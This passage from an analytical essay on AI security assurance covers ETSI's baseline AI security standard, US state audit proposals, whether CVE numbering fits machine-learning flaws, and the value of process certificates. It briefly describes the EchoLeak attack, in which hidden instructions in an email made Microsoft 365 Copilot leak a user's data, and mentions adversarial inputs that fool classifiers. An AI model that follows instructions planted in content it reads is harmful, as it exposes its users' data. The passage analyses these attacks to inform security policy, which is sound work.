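In 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223, which it has since turned into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements are not limited to high-risk systems, so the email assistant's developer could use them too. Their 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement and include assessing threats, protecting training data, testing before release and monitoring the system in use.

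Meeting these requirements mainly shows that a developer followed a process. They require testing but don't set a maximum success rate for attacks. They deal with updates more directly than many process rules, because developers have to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Developers are also expected to provide a security update after a new attack, where possible. But developers decide which updates are major, and one that retrains often may be tempted to classify few of its updates as major.

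In the United States, some states have turned to outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 is about audits of AI. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. Enrolment is evidence about the auditor, so it is less direct evidence about the model than an audit of the developer would be. It still addresses a weakness of outside audits, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

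How much an audit establishes depends on the question the auditor has to answer. An auditor can usually determine whether a developer followed its own written safety plan, because the plan and the records are documents, but this attests only to the developer's process. To determine whether the email assistant resists prompt injection, the auditor needs a stated attacker, a budget and a pass mark. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe complained that the laws and proposals they reviewed set requirements for the finished product but no measurements for judging it, and the word "appropriate" in Article 15 has the same problem.

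An auditor could hire five teams to attack the assistant for a week and report that all of them failed. That result would probably be more useful to a buyer than a review of documents, but it would go out of date sooner. The next retraining might make the assistant easier to attack, or someone might publish a better attack the day after the test. A finding about the developer's procedures would still hold in either case.

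### Flaws without a version or a patch

A buyer needs to hear about newly found flaws to know whether a certificate or an audit is still a good guide. For ordinary software, the main system is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw a number. Suppose a scanner finds that a company's web server runs version 2.2.31 of the program Apache. It looks up that version and finds CVE-2017-9788, and the company installs a newer version. Spring and colleagues explain that US security rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, and that people usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

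This works when a flaw belongs to a version and a patch removes it. Ordinary bugs in machine-learning software fit well enough, and a memory error in the TensorFlow library has a CVE number. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if weaknesses in the learning methods themselves got numbers too. Their test case was a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, where several of them worked, warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers. Several parts of the system broke down:

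- **Severity.** The usual scoring method gave the flaw 10 out of 10, because in a reasonable worst case the classifier is steering a car. A spam filter trained by the same method would inherit that score.
- **Affected versions.** Nobody owns gradient descent, and companies rarely reveal which methods their products use, so a scanner can't look the flaw up.
- **Repair.** There was no known secure way to train a model by gradient descent. Users could only limit who was able to reach the system, or decide that it was worth the risk.
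- **Disclosure.** Security researchers usually warn a vendor before they publish. Machine-learning researchers tended to publish attacks without any warning, and for a general method it is unclear whom they would warn.

They also had to decide whether the flaw counted as a vulnerability, since their definition requires "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". They suggested that the policy could be an acceptable error rate, known as an accuracy-bounded policy. An attacker would violate it by repeatedly sending inputs that are otherwise rare, pushing the error rate above the limit. They warned, though, that "stochastic policies can be difficult for security analysts to reason about".

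Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw qualified for a CVE number under a literal reading of the rules, and that one number would have to cover every product trained this way. Several of them still thought it would fit better in a catalogue of general weaknesses. That seems right, because a number that permanently applies to almost every neural network doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

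Vendors have since found a workable compromise for some attacks by assigning an identifier to the flaw in the product. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a user's data, an attack they called EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

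This case fitted the system because it had a vendor, a product and a repair. But the record covers only one way of attacking one product, and the underlying weakness remains. A customer who reads that a vendor has fixed a prompt injection can conclude only that the reported attack no longer works. Hosted services often have no version number to check, so the customer has to take the provider's word that the repair is still in place after the next retraining.

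If a company builds a product on a downloaded open model and someone later finds a flaw in the original, the company will learn that it is affected only if it recorded where its model came from.

### Are process certificates worth having?

The best argument for process certificates is that many failures are failures of process. An auditor could have spotted the risk behind CrowdStrike's faulty update by reviewing the company's release procedure, without testing any software. Similarly, in the earlier example, a certified monitoring procedure that cut the time to notice the attack from ten days to two would shorten the exposure window from 20 days to 12, even if the model were no harder to fool.

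Process rules also give a small supplier a starting point. CEN-CENELEC argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into usable engineering practice. A supplier that has never thought about poisoned training data would probably do better with the draft cybersecurity standard than without it.

Buyers may mistake a certificate about the developer for a certificate about the product. The law makes this mistake easier by presuming that a provider who follows a listed standard meets the corresponding requirements. Few buyers will read in the draft's introduction that it offers no guarantee against all attacks. Cullen and colleagues had the same worry about mathematical certificates, which at least describe the model. Developers may also spend money on whatever an auditor can check most easily. Records are easier to check than resistance to a skilled attacker,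 so a developer with a limited budget might improve its paperwork and hire fewer red-teamers.

Which effect is larger probably depends on what the buyer does with the certificate. A recruiter choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers learns something useful if only one has procedures for handling a reported attack. But a recruiter who relies on the certificate and lets the system reject applicants without anyone reading their CVs has removed a protection the certificate does not replace.
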